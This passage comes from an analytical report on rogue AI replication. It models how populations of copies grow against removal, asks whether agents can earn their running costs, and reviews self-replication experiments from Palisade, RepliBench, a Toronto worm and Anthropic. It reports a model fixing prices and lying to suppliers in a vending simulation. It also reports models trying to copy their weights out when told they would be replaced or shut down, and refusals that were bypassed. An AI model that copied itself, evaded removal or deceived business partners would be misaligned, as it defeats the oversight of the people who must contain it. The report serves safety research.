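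The number of copies therefore can't grow without limit. But a cap on copies only limits the harm per day, and total harm can keep rising. If only 100,000 machines were usable and nobody removed any copies, the 90-day total in the example would be about $2.4 billion instead of $34 billion. After that, the copies would do another $100 million of damage every day until people stopped them or there was nothing left to damage.

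Two other effects may slow growth before the machines run out. Copies that sell the same service push down its price, leaving less surplus to pay for new copies. A large population is also easier to notice, which would raise d. This second effect could fail if removal takes skilled work, because responders could then remove only a limited number of copies a day. If that limit were 100 in the worked example, they could contain a population of 500 but not one above about 580, which would add more than 100 copies a day. Once responders reached their limit, the removal rate per copy would fall as the population grew.

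Experiments so far have been too small to show much exponential growth. Guan and colleagues ran their worm 15 times for seven days on an isolated network of 33 machines, which has room for only five doublings. The worm copied itself to about 20 machines on average. Growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as fewer machines were left to infect and those left were harder to exploit. Cumulative infections in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also grew roughly linearly, and R fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one exploitable weakness and installed no antivirus software or active firewall, so their results can't show what R would be on a defended network.

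AI populations would probably also grow more slowly than classic worms. *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases* describes a worm that initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, about 40,000 times as fast as the copies in the worked example. People could not have removed it machine by machine, but they might keep up with a population that takes days to double. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts told Live Science that moving a large model's hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. However, people can stop an ordinary worm by patching the fixed set of flaws it exploits, while a worm that writes new attacks for each machine may find another way in.

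### Copies that cooperate, and copies that differ

The two-rate model treats copies as independent and identical. Real copies might share an account with one hosting company, so the discovery of one could lead to the removal of all of them. For ten such copies, the chance of dying out would be closer to the 82% for one copy than to the 14% for ten independent ones.

Copies might also help each other. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, start from a model much like the one above. Let q be the probability that a copy's attempt to add more copies succeeds, κ the average number that a success adds, and μ the fraction of the population lost during the time an attempt takes. Independent copies multiply if q is above μ/κ, however many there are. If they pool their work on a joint attempt, the probability of success rises with their number N. In an example that starts from a tested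 group of 16 agents with a 10% success rate,

p(N) = 1 − 0.9(N/16)^−g,

where g measures the gain from collaboration. With g at 0.035, each doubling of the group reduces the probability of failure by only about 2.4%. But if break-even is a 20% success rate, a group larger than about 463 will grow, while a smaller one will shrink. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population in decline and could wrongly conclude that 1,000 of the same agents were safe.

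The critical number is very uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted g to published results for one, four and 16 agents on a test of writing software exploits, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. Across that range, the critical number in the example falls from about 1,800 to about 90. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test did not involve agents adding members to their group. The model also assumes that one joint success lets every member add copies, and that larger groups are no easier to detect. In a variant where large groups become hard to coordinate, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

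If such a threshold exists, it would make correction easier in one respect, because people would not have to find every copy. Once they had pushed the population below the critical number, the remaining copies would tend to die out. Independent copies with R above 1, by contrast, can regrow from a few survivors.

Different ways of spreading can also reinforce each other. The Conficker worm of 2008 searched for computers to infect locally, in neighbouring networks and across the whole internet. In *Hybrid Epidemics*, Zhang, Zhou and Chain (2014) fitted a model to data from the worm's first day and found that none of the three methods alone would have caused an epidemic. Cadotte proves a similar result for two lineages of agents that decline alone but grow when each raises the other's rate of reproduction. An evaluator who tests each route or each type of agent separately could find R below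 1 every time, even when the population as a whole is growing.

Finally, removal changes which copies are left. Suppose that 99 copies last five days on average, while one hides better, lasts ten, and passes this trait on. R for the whole population starts at about 0.87. On average, the total falls to about 52 copies after five weeks, which would look like success, but it returns to about 100 by day 60, and four in five of those copies are the better-hidden kind. There is a 58% chance that the original better-hidden copy's line dies out. If it survives, the removal time people measured in the first month would no longer apply to the copies they were trying to remove.

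## Whether AI systems can earn their own running costs

A population of agents that rents its machines can grow only if its copies earn more than they spend. Let w be what an agent earns per hour of running, p the price of the compute it uses in that hour, and f its other costs, such as fees, stock and failed attempts. It can keep going without new money only if

w ≥ p + f.

### What an hour of running costs

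An agent can rent chips or pay a company that already runs the model. Through 2025, specialist cloud companies typically charged $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that researchers often use as a unit of compute. At $2.50 an hour, one H100 costs $21,900 a year. A model with 400 gigabytes of weights would need at least six, since each has 80 gigabytes of memory and five would have no room for anything but the weights. Hosts often rent them out in sets of eight, which would cost $20 an hour. MiniMax's figure of a dollar an hour for M2.5 is much lower, partly because a hosting company can share its chips among many customers. An agent that ran its own weights, so that no model provider could refuse it, might therefore pay many times that figure unless other copies shared the server.

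Companies that run models usually charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Akka, a software company, estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by roughly 90% a year. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written.

However, agents use many tokens. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) explains that most of the cost comes from rereading the growing text before each action. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a task of 100 steps requires reading about 10 million tokens, which costs $2 at the new Luna price. A task of 200 steps requires reading about 40 million and costs $8, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the cost. Providers often charge less for rereading the same text. An agent can also delete old text, but it may lose information it needs. Jiaxin Pei,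 a researcher at the lab, says agents can't predict their own token costs, so an agent may accept a job without knowing whether the payment will cover them.

### A simulated vending machine

In February 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems, released Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The founders thought this was probably the simplest business possible, but early models often failed at it. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast episode, the founders describe a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up on the business, saw that a $2 daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report the fee to the FBI as cybercrime. Newer models survive the full simulated year.

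The second version of Vending-Bench adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Each model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and goes bankrupt after missing the daily fee ten times, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. In July 2026, Andon Labs had three models compete. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If it also started with $500, it gained about $10,700, or $1.22 an hour over the year.

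Whether a business of that size could pay for the model that manages it depends on the model's price. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at $100 per million, the price given in the benchmark's instructions. At the Luna price, the same output would cost $72 to $120, although a cheaper model might manage the business worse.

Claude Opus 5 earned some of its money in ways that might not last. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes how the model agreed to fix prices with its competitors, secretly undercut them, and lied to suppliers. It broke 11 agreements. A real business that did this for a year could lose its suppliers, and price-fixing is illegal in most countries.

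### Project Vend

In 2025, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic tested the idea with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message.

The shop lost money. Claudius didn't take up a $100 offer for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It sold many metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Employees also talked it into discounts, which it promised to end but brought back within days. Andon Labs helped by restocking the shelves and, without Claudius's knowledge, acting as its wholesaler.

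The second phase used newer Claude models and better tools, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some of the improvement may have occurred because the Anthropic employees who bought from Claudius had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

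People still did a lot of the work. They delivered and stacked the goods, and Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase. They also stopped the agents from making an onion futures contract, which a 1958 US law bans, and from hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, they persuaded it to give away its inventory.

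In early 2026, Planned Obsolescence still listed running a vending machine profitably among the things Claude Opus 4.5 could not do, although Anthropic had recently reported profits with an earlier model. These claims can both be true if the first means running the machine without people to rescue the model. By June, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought the office machine was doing about as well as people could. Petersson was judging his own company's project, and the machine was in an office full of people interested in AI.

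### A shop and a café

Andon Labs then tried businesses with rent and staff. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude and is unrelated to OpenAI's model of that name. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) gives the terms: a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000 in the bank, and an instruction to turn a profit. Luna found painters, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants, but it also kept ordering candles.

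By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The balance had fallen by about $8,000 a month, although some of that spending went on setup and unsold stock. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the project's backers are covering the rent for three years. If Luna also had to pay the rent, the balance would fall by about $15,500 a month and the remaining money would last less than four months.

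A clerk at the shop said the job was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. In August, Luna, the AI manager, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, with a budget of just over $21,000 and an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Within weeks the café had made $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left, mostly because of setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts Mona's mistakes, which included ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. In November the café was still making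 fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) adds that on many days Mona's tokens alone cost at least as much as the café took in, before counting coffee, rent and the baristas' wages.

### Agents looking for work online

Running a café is a harder way for an AI agent to cover its costs than working online, which needs no premises or staff. Andon Labs tried online work with an office agent called Bengt, which it told to make a small sum of money. Bengt immediately signed up to TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, as both a worker and a customer, to try to profit from the difference in price. It also started a design studio and tried to sell simple graphics for $100 each. Andon Labs' founders think an agent could already run an online shop or a basic software business, but that such a business would probably fail whether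 a person or an agent ran it.

Other reports come from people or programs that describe themselves as agents. Nobody has confirmed who wrote them, but they still help show what blocks an agent. *I'm an AI agent trying to earn $100 in Bitcoin* reports an income of about $0.03 after 72 hours. Running M2.5 for that long would cost about $72, or 2,400 times that income. The agent could get into only five of the more than 20 platforms it tried.

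In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published a more detailed account, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, which reproduces an email from a self-described Claude agent with a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to reach $10. Its operator paid separately for the model. The rules forbade the agent to borrow the operator's identity, forge documents or deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asked. Reaching $10 would have meant earning about 22 cents an hour, less than a quarter of the hourly cost of running M2.5.

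The agent reported that it never got as far as an identity check. Websites blocked it with puzzles designed to exclude bots, or rejected it because its internet address belonged to a data centre. One site deleted a post because the account was less than a week old. Payment services would have taken at least two days to release any money, which was longer than the experiment lasted.

### Money raised and money earned

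Cryptocurrency seems to suit agents better, because anyone can create a wallet without a bank. Schneier's correspondent tried a marketplace that pays agents in cryptocurrency for completing tasks, and it accepted the agent without an identity check. But the marketplace advertised about twice as much in rewards as it held. The only task that would pay quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 for a chance at $10.50.

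The large sums in stories about cryptocurrency agents usually come from investors, who buy a project's tokens in the hope that the price will rise, so these sums don't show that the agent can do anything people would pay for. Market value also overstates what the investors paid. If a project creates a billion tokens and sells ten million of them at one cent each, the tokens have a market value of $10 million, but the project has received $100,000.

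Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey ran on social media, is the best-known case. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Someone else later launched a token that the chatbot promoted, and the token's market value briefly passed $1 billion, though mostly on paper. Neither the gift nor the token's value was payment for work.

Where the money comes from may not matter for correction, though. A gift of $50,000 would pay for M2.5 to run continuously for more than five years. A single agent can therefore last a long time on donations without breaking even, but a growing population can do so only if the donations grow too.

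### Fraud as a source of income

In its 2024 work on rogue replication, METR used business email fraud to estimate how much money a large population of AI agents might make. In this type of fraud, criminals impersonate a supplier or an executive to trick a company into paying them. METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The FBI recorded about $2.77 billion in losses from this fraud in 2024, and 5% of that is $139 million. METR's figure would therefore require total losses larger than the FBI recorded. Actual losses are plausibly larger, since many victims never report them and the FBI's reports come mainly from Americans. The table shows how many H100s each income could rent for a year, alongside METR's danger threshold of 10,000.

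| Income per year | At $2 an hour | At $2.50 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $139 million | 7,900 | 6,300 | 5,300 |
| $200 million | 11,400 | 9,100 | 7,600 |
| $300 million | 17,100 | 13,700 | 11,400 |

At $2.50 an hour, 10,000 chips would cost $219 million a year, or 7.9% of the losses the FBI recorded. METR's estimate is therefore roughly enough to reach the danger mark, but only if the agents spend almost everything on chips.

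They probably couldn't, because banks freeze or recover some stolen payments and the people who launder the rest take a share. The 5% is also an assumption about how successful the agents would be, and existing criminals can use the same AI models to defend their share of the market. But one copy of M2.5 would need only about 0.0003% of the recorded losses to cover its running costs, so fraud could support a few agents long before it could support a dangerous number.

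### Identity, accounts and legal standing

The law generally doesn't treat an AI system as a person, so the system can't own money, sign a lease or sue a customer who refuses to pay. Banks and many hosting companies also have to know who their customers are, and models struggled with identity checks in RepliBench, a British set of tests from 2025. In *168 Cycles Blocked*, blazov describes an agent that completed 27 of its 41 goals. The other 14 each required a password, key or account that the agent couldn't get by itself.

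A person can act for the agent. Andon Labs does this openly. Its founders signed the shop's lease, and the company obtained the permits and employs the staff. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that people could set up an American company, give software control of it through the company's own rules, and then withdraw. It is unclear whether courts would accept such a company, and a person would still have to set it up.

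A human front man solves the identity problem but makes the agent dependent on one person again. That person can close the account or keep the money, and the agent can't sue to get it back. An agent with several front men would be safer, but it would have to pay them all, and any of them could report it.

Account closures are mainly a problem for agents with little money. If a platform holds payments for 14 days, an agent that costs a dollar an hour to run needs $336 to keep running during the wait. The agent with $4.75 could not have covered that, but one with a few thousand dollars could do so easily. If the platform then closes the account and keeps the balance, the agent also loses two weeks' income.

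Competition may be harder to overcome. Legitimate businesses can give the same model the same job, along with a bank account, a good reputation and some help when it gets stuck. If competition pushes the price of a service down towards their costs, an agent that also has to hide or pay a front man will make a loss. To avoid this, it would need work that legitimate businesses won't do, or lower costs than theirs.

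An agent that ran on other people's machines without paying would have lower costs. The worm that Guan and colleagues built paid nothing for the machines it ran on, so it didn't need an income.

### How far agents are from paying their way

As of December 2026, none of the agents in these experiments has covered its running costs without help. The office vending machine comes closest, but people stock it and its customers work in the same building. The public record may understate how often agents succeed, because Andon Labs publishes its failures as useful research, while someone whose agent was making money would have a good reason to keep the method secret.

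Cheaper models will help some agents more than others. On a day when Mona's tokens cost as much as the café took in, an 80% price cut would reduce token costs to a fifth of revenue, but the café would still have to pay rent and wages. An online agent may have almost no costs besides compute, but even if prices fell by 90% a year, the agent that earned $0.03 would need more than three years to break even on the same income. It would have broken even immediately if a platform had let it take a single $72 job.

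## Whether AI systems can copy themselves onto other machines

An agent that can't earn enough to rent a second machine could still copy itself by breaking into one. Either way, it then has to move its weights there, start them running, and launch a new agent that can repeat the process. A failure at any step leaves no working copy. If an agent managed each of these four steps 80% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would complete all four in 41% of attempts. Tests of single steps can therefore make a model look closer to replicating than it is.

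### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

The agents that ARC Evals tested in 2023 were clearly far from replicating. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University claimed that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the claim, explains that the researchers used two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which were weaker than the best models of the time. Llama made a running copy of itself on a separate filesystem in 50% of trials, and Qwen did so in 90%.

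The commentary found the result only partly concerning and objected to gaps in the statistics. Percentages like these could come from as few as ten trials per model, and five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. The design is a bigger limitation. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, point out that the agents in this line of work already had access to the target. Copying files and starting a program is routine system administration, and a model that can do it when given access may still be unable to gain that access by itself.

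In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto new compute, and persisting there for a long time. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was a credible threat yet, but that all were improving rapidly. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of nine.

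Those scores count a task as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time will pass more often than not. This may be fair for a step that an agent can retry, such as opening an account with a cloud company, but it is too generous for a step where one mistake alerts the owner of the machine.

AISI uses the results to rule out replication. A model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but passing every one wouldn't prove that it could. The five models were good at obtaining compute, for instance by navigating a cloud company's website, but worse at installing themselves on it and staying there. Many of the outside services, such as payment processors, were simulated. AISI's December 2025 trends report gave success rates above 60% for two newer models on simplified replication tasks. The test becomes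 less useful as scores rise, because only low scores are evidence that a model can't replicate.

### Breaking in and installing a model

Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in 2026. They gave an agent on one machine a single prompt that told it to break into a second machine and install a working model there, along with the scaffolding to run it as an agent. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests. Each target ran a web application with one common type of flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, and had no additional defences.

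Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers. Air and colleagues therefore gave them the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, to install in place of their own. The table shows the results for a first target. The published rates exclude runs where the model refused, but the last column includes them.

| Model | What it installed | Runs | Refusals | Success when it tried | Success over all runs |
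|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
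| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later. The rise from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 is too large to be due to chance, even though each model made only 36 attempts. The Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) did as well as GPT-5.4 when both tried, and it runs on a single data-centre chip.

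On easy targets, at least, moving and starting a large model seems harder than hacking into the machine. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the part of the agent responsible for copying found the model files in only 26%. Qwen3.5-35B took control in 36% of its runs and never produced a working copy. These results fit the weak installation scores in RepliBench.

The 81% is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 produced an agent that runs on a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, so it doesn't measure how often a system reproduces itself. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its attempts at the first target. When Air and colleagues used successful copies to attack further machines with different flaws, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce another, and would have to do so before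 someone removed it.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Each machine had a different flaw, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. Seventeen attempts of similar length would take roughly 15 hours. But Air and colleagues had set up each machine so that the agent could find the next target under a fixed name, and every target had a chip with enough memory for the model. A rogue agent would have to search the internet for machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough, and it would risk discovery each time it failed.

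Critics point to the weakness of the targets and the size of the models. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly thought the test environments were too easy to attack. The experts who warned Live Science about suspicious network traffic also doubted that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could currently copy itself, because it needs so much hardware. One of them, Watkins, was more worried about attackers using AI systems than about the systems roaming the internet by themselves.

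The objection about size is weaker for small models. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes, which takes about seven minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of transferring them between machines, though the researchers had not suggested this. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often. A large download from Hugging Face might attract little attention on a network where developers work with AI every day, but it would stand out on an accounting department's network.

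While models improved at these tests, developers attached fewer consequences to the results. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication. The company reduced the capability to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

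### A worm that adapts to each machine

The worm that Guan and colleagues built at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere spread through a more varied network than Palisade's agents did, one that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. In an average run, the worm identified about 31 weaknesses, took control of 23 machines and copied itself to about 20 of them. Its longest line of copies ran to seven generations, and the average was about five.

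The worm seldom failed to copy itself onto a machine it had taken control of, whereas Palisade's agents often failed at that step. One reason is probably that the worm's copies had less to install. In the main runs, they sent their requests to a shared pool of processors instead of running the model on the captured machines' own chips. Guan and colleagues separately tested installing the model on captured hardware, and it worked 68.8% of the time. Their experiments therefore support each part of the claim that the worm can run on stolen compute, but the main runs don't show it doing so for a week.

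Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. This is the rate for a single attack, so it can be lower than the share of machines that received a copy, which was 62%. A worm with a week to work can fail many times and still reach more machines than the single-attack rate would suggest.

The worm used an open-weight model small enough for one chip. Earlier researchers had dismissed such models as too weak for this kind of attack because they lose track of what they have tried and know too little about security. Guan and colleagues argue that the models already reason well enough but lack information. Their scaffolding supplied technical details when the model needed them. The worm also read published security notices to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended.

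This makes a model's failure on a test like RepliBench less reassuring, since the model might succeed with better scaffolding. Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out improvements that would have helped the worm hide, so their result could understate what a determined criminal's worm would achieve. However, the test network had weak defences, so the result overstates what the worm would achieve on a well-run network.

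### Television boxes and simulated devices

Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm both needed a machine with a powerful chip. Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, investigated whether cheap household devices could replace it. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had four gigabytes of memory, too little for one box to hold the whole model.

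The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, so an agent would need about three days to write 100,000 tokens. A population of agents running on such devices would therefore grow slowly, as Zhou and Freeman expect, and would be useless for attacks that depend on quick reactions. The devices might still suit an agent that doesn't need to act quickly, particularly since people rarely check what their TV boxes are running.

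In another experiment, a model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Ordinary malware usually carries instructions for particular devices, while a model can try to figure out how an unfamiliar one works. Zhou and Freeman also found that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

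The experiment closest to replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, with a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the test that completed the whole cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With only five trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

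The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two limitations that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge. The simulated devices had an open connection that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off, but this one relied on the server, and switching that off would presumably have stopped the spread.

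Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected the whole demonstration. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly told to spread, and that the researchers had left the machines open. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, adding that even then it did not support the headline. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar criticisms. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the work as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

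Kurtzer is right that the experiment does not show whether a model can break into other machines. The Palisade and Toronto experiments do provide evidence on this, though only for machines with known weaknesses. The explicit instruction matters less, because a criminal would also tell a worm to spread. Kurtzer's criticism is strongest against the word "self-replicating", since the model that did the copying never moved. Anthropic states these limits in its post, which answers part of the criticism, but someone who read only the headline would not know them.

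### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman estimated how quickly small open-weight models had been improving and projected the trend forward. If it continued, a small model would match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon afterwards. They call this a rough estimate. As of early December 2026, the projected date is a few weeks away.

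Other tests give mixed evidence. Qwen3.6-27B already has fewer than 30 billion parameters, and it completed Palisade's sequence in a third of its attempts in May. But it did so on standard data-centre hardware, which is much easier to set up than a collection of unfamiliar TV boxes.

In November, Hintze (2026) tested a different task in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Models had to write a program that trains a tiny new model, which then writes out the same program. Of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, two succeeded (Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B). Hintze also ran eighteen models of up to 30 billion parameters in compressed form on local hardware, and all of them failed. The task doesn't involve finding or entering other machines, so it can't settle the forecast, but the results suggest that models of this size are close to the borderline of being able to do demanding,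 many-step work.

Even if the forecast proves correct, a small model will only have matched GLM-5.2 on machines that need no login. On real devices, the model would also have to gain access, and it could plan only as fast as the captured hardware allowed. GLM-5.2 did not face this speed limit because it had its own server.

### Which parts of the sequence each test included

The experiments simplified different things, so their success rates can't be compared directly.

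| Test | How the agent got in | What reached the new machine | Further copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | Researchers provided access | The model itself | Not shown |
| Palisade, open models | One easy flaw | The model itself | Three machines in a row |
| Palisade, closed models | One easy flaw | An open-weight model | Not shown |
| Toronto worm | At least one weakness on every machine | The agent program, with the model in a separate test | Up to seven generations |
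| Anthropic, simulated devices | No login needed | A model small enough for the device | Eight machines, directed from one server |

The open models Palisade tested come closest to end-to-end replication, because the same model broke in, moved its own weights and produced copies that repeated the process. None of these experiments had defenders who looked for copies and removed them, so they provide some evidence about how fast copies might appear but no estimate of R. The agents also never had to pay for machines or look for suitable ones on the open internet.

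### Agents that copy themselves without their weights

Most agents rely on a company's model and don't hold any weights themselves. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers such agents, including those built with the free program OpenClaw. A small set of text files defines each agent and includes its instructions and memory. The program that runs the agents is public, so an agent could reproduce by copying its files to another server and starting the program there.

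An agent that uses a model running elsewhere can copy itself without moving the model, which removes the hardest part of the Palisade test. Its files might total less than a megabyte, while even a small capable model takes up tens of gigabytes. The new server needs no special chip, and the transfer would not stand out on a network. An agent that could never steal or install its own model might still be able to make copies of itself. The Toronto worm already does something similar on small devices, where its copies hold the agent program and rely on a remote model.

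The disadvantage for the agent is that it depends on the company that runs the model. The company can read the agent's requests, may notice that no human is involved, and can close the account, which stops every copy that uses it. Copies with separate accounts would be harder to link, and an agent could switch providers with few changes to its files. It could also use a host that serves open-weight models, although a weaker model might run the agent badly. According to the essay, such agents are not a likely existential threat, but they might do harm comparable to that of computer viruses and would probably be about as hard to shut down.

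Text files also make it easier for a population to change over time. Hintze observes that copying a weights file is easy and exact, so there is no variation between generations for natural selection to act on. But an agent can edit its instructions and memory, and its copies start with the edited version. This happened on a small scale in Anthropic's experiment, where the notes helped later copies do better at setting up a model without any retraining.

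A model could also vary its weights by training a successor instead of copying itself. In Hintze's experiments, a program of 1,791 characters trained a network with about 1.2 million parameters that could only write the program out again. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. Teaching a successor general knowledge takes far more data and computation. Even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it took billions of tokens and days of processor time, and the successor learned only part of what its parent knew. Hintze considers this infeasible for large models at present. A capable model could reproduce with much less computation by copying files, whether they hold weights or instructions.

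### Ability and inclination

Palisade, the Toronto group and Anthropic all told their agents to spread, so they tested what models can do when asked, not whether a model would try to spread unprompted. Air and colleagues call the first capability and the second propensity, and they measured only capability.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested how readily 21 models would copy themselves. The models had access to a cluster of machines run by Kubernetes, software that starts and stops copies of programs as demand changes. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the models attempted to replicate when under operational pressure. Starting more copies is the normal way to handle extra demand on such a cluster, so a model that starts too many may be using a legitimate tool badly. The copies also stay on machines that the operator can switch off. It would be more serious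 if a few copies ended up outside the cluster, as in Cadotte's example of the coding agent.

Attempts to escape are a better sign of the inclination people worry about. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and co-authors in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Futurism describes a similar case, in which an older version of ChatGPT was told that it was being shut down and tried to copy itself to another drive. This happened in a simulated environment, where a model may treat the situation as a puzzle or a story. Such tests show that the behaviour can occur, but they are a poor guide to how often it would occur in ordinary use.

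Refusals give some evidence in the other direction. In the Palisade runs, GPT-5.4 declined more than half the time and Qwen3.5-122B declined 77 times out of 124, while Claude Opus 4 never declined. The wording of the prompts varied, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by safety. Refusals also depend on how the request is made. When Hintze asked Claude Opus 5.5 directly for a self-replicating program, the provider's content filter blocked the request, but the same model, working as a coding agent, had already written the self-replicating programs for Hintze's main experiments.

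Refusals also offer little protection against someone who retrains an open model to comply. That person needs to prompt the model only once, because each copy can pass the prompt to the next. In Palisade's demonstration across four countries, the agent gave each new copy the original prompt, which told it to break into another machine and install itself there.

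## Who can stop a running AI system, and how well removal works

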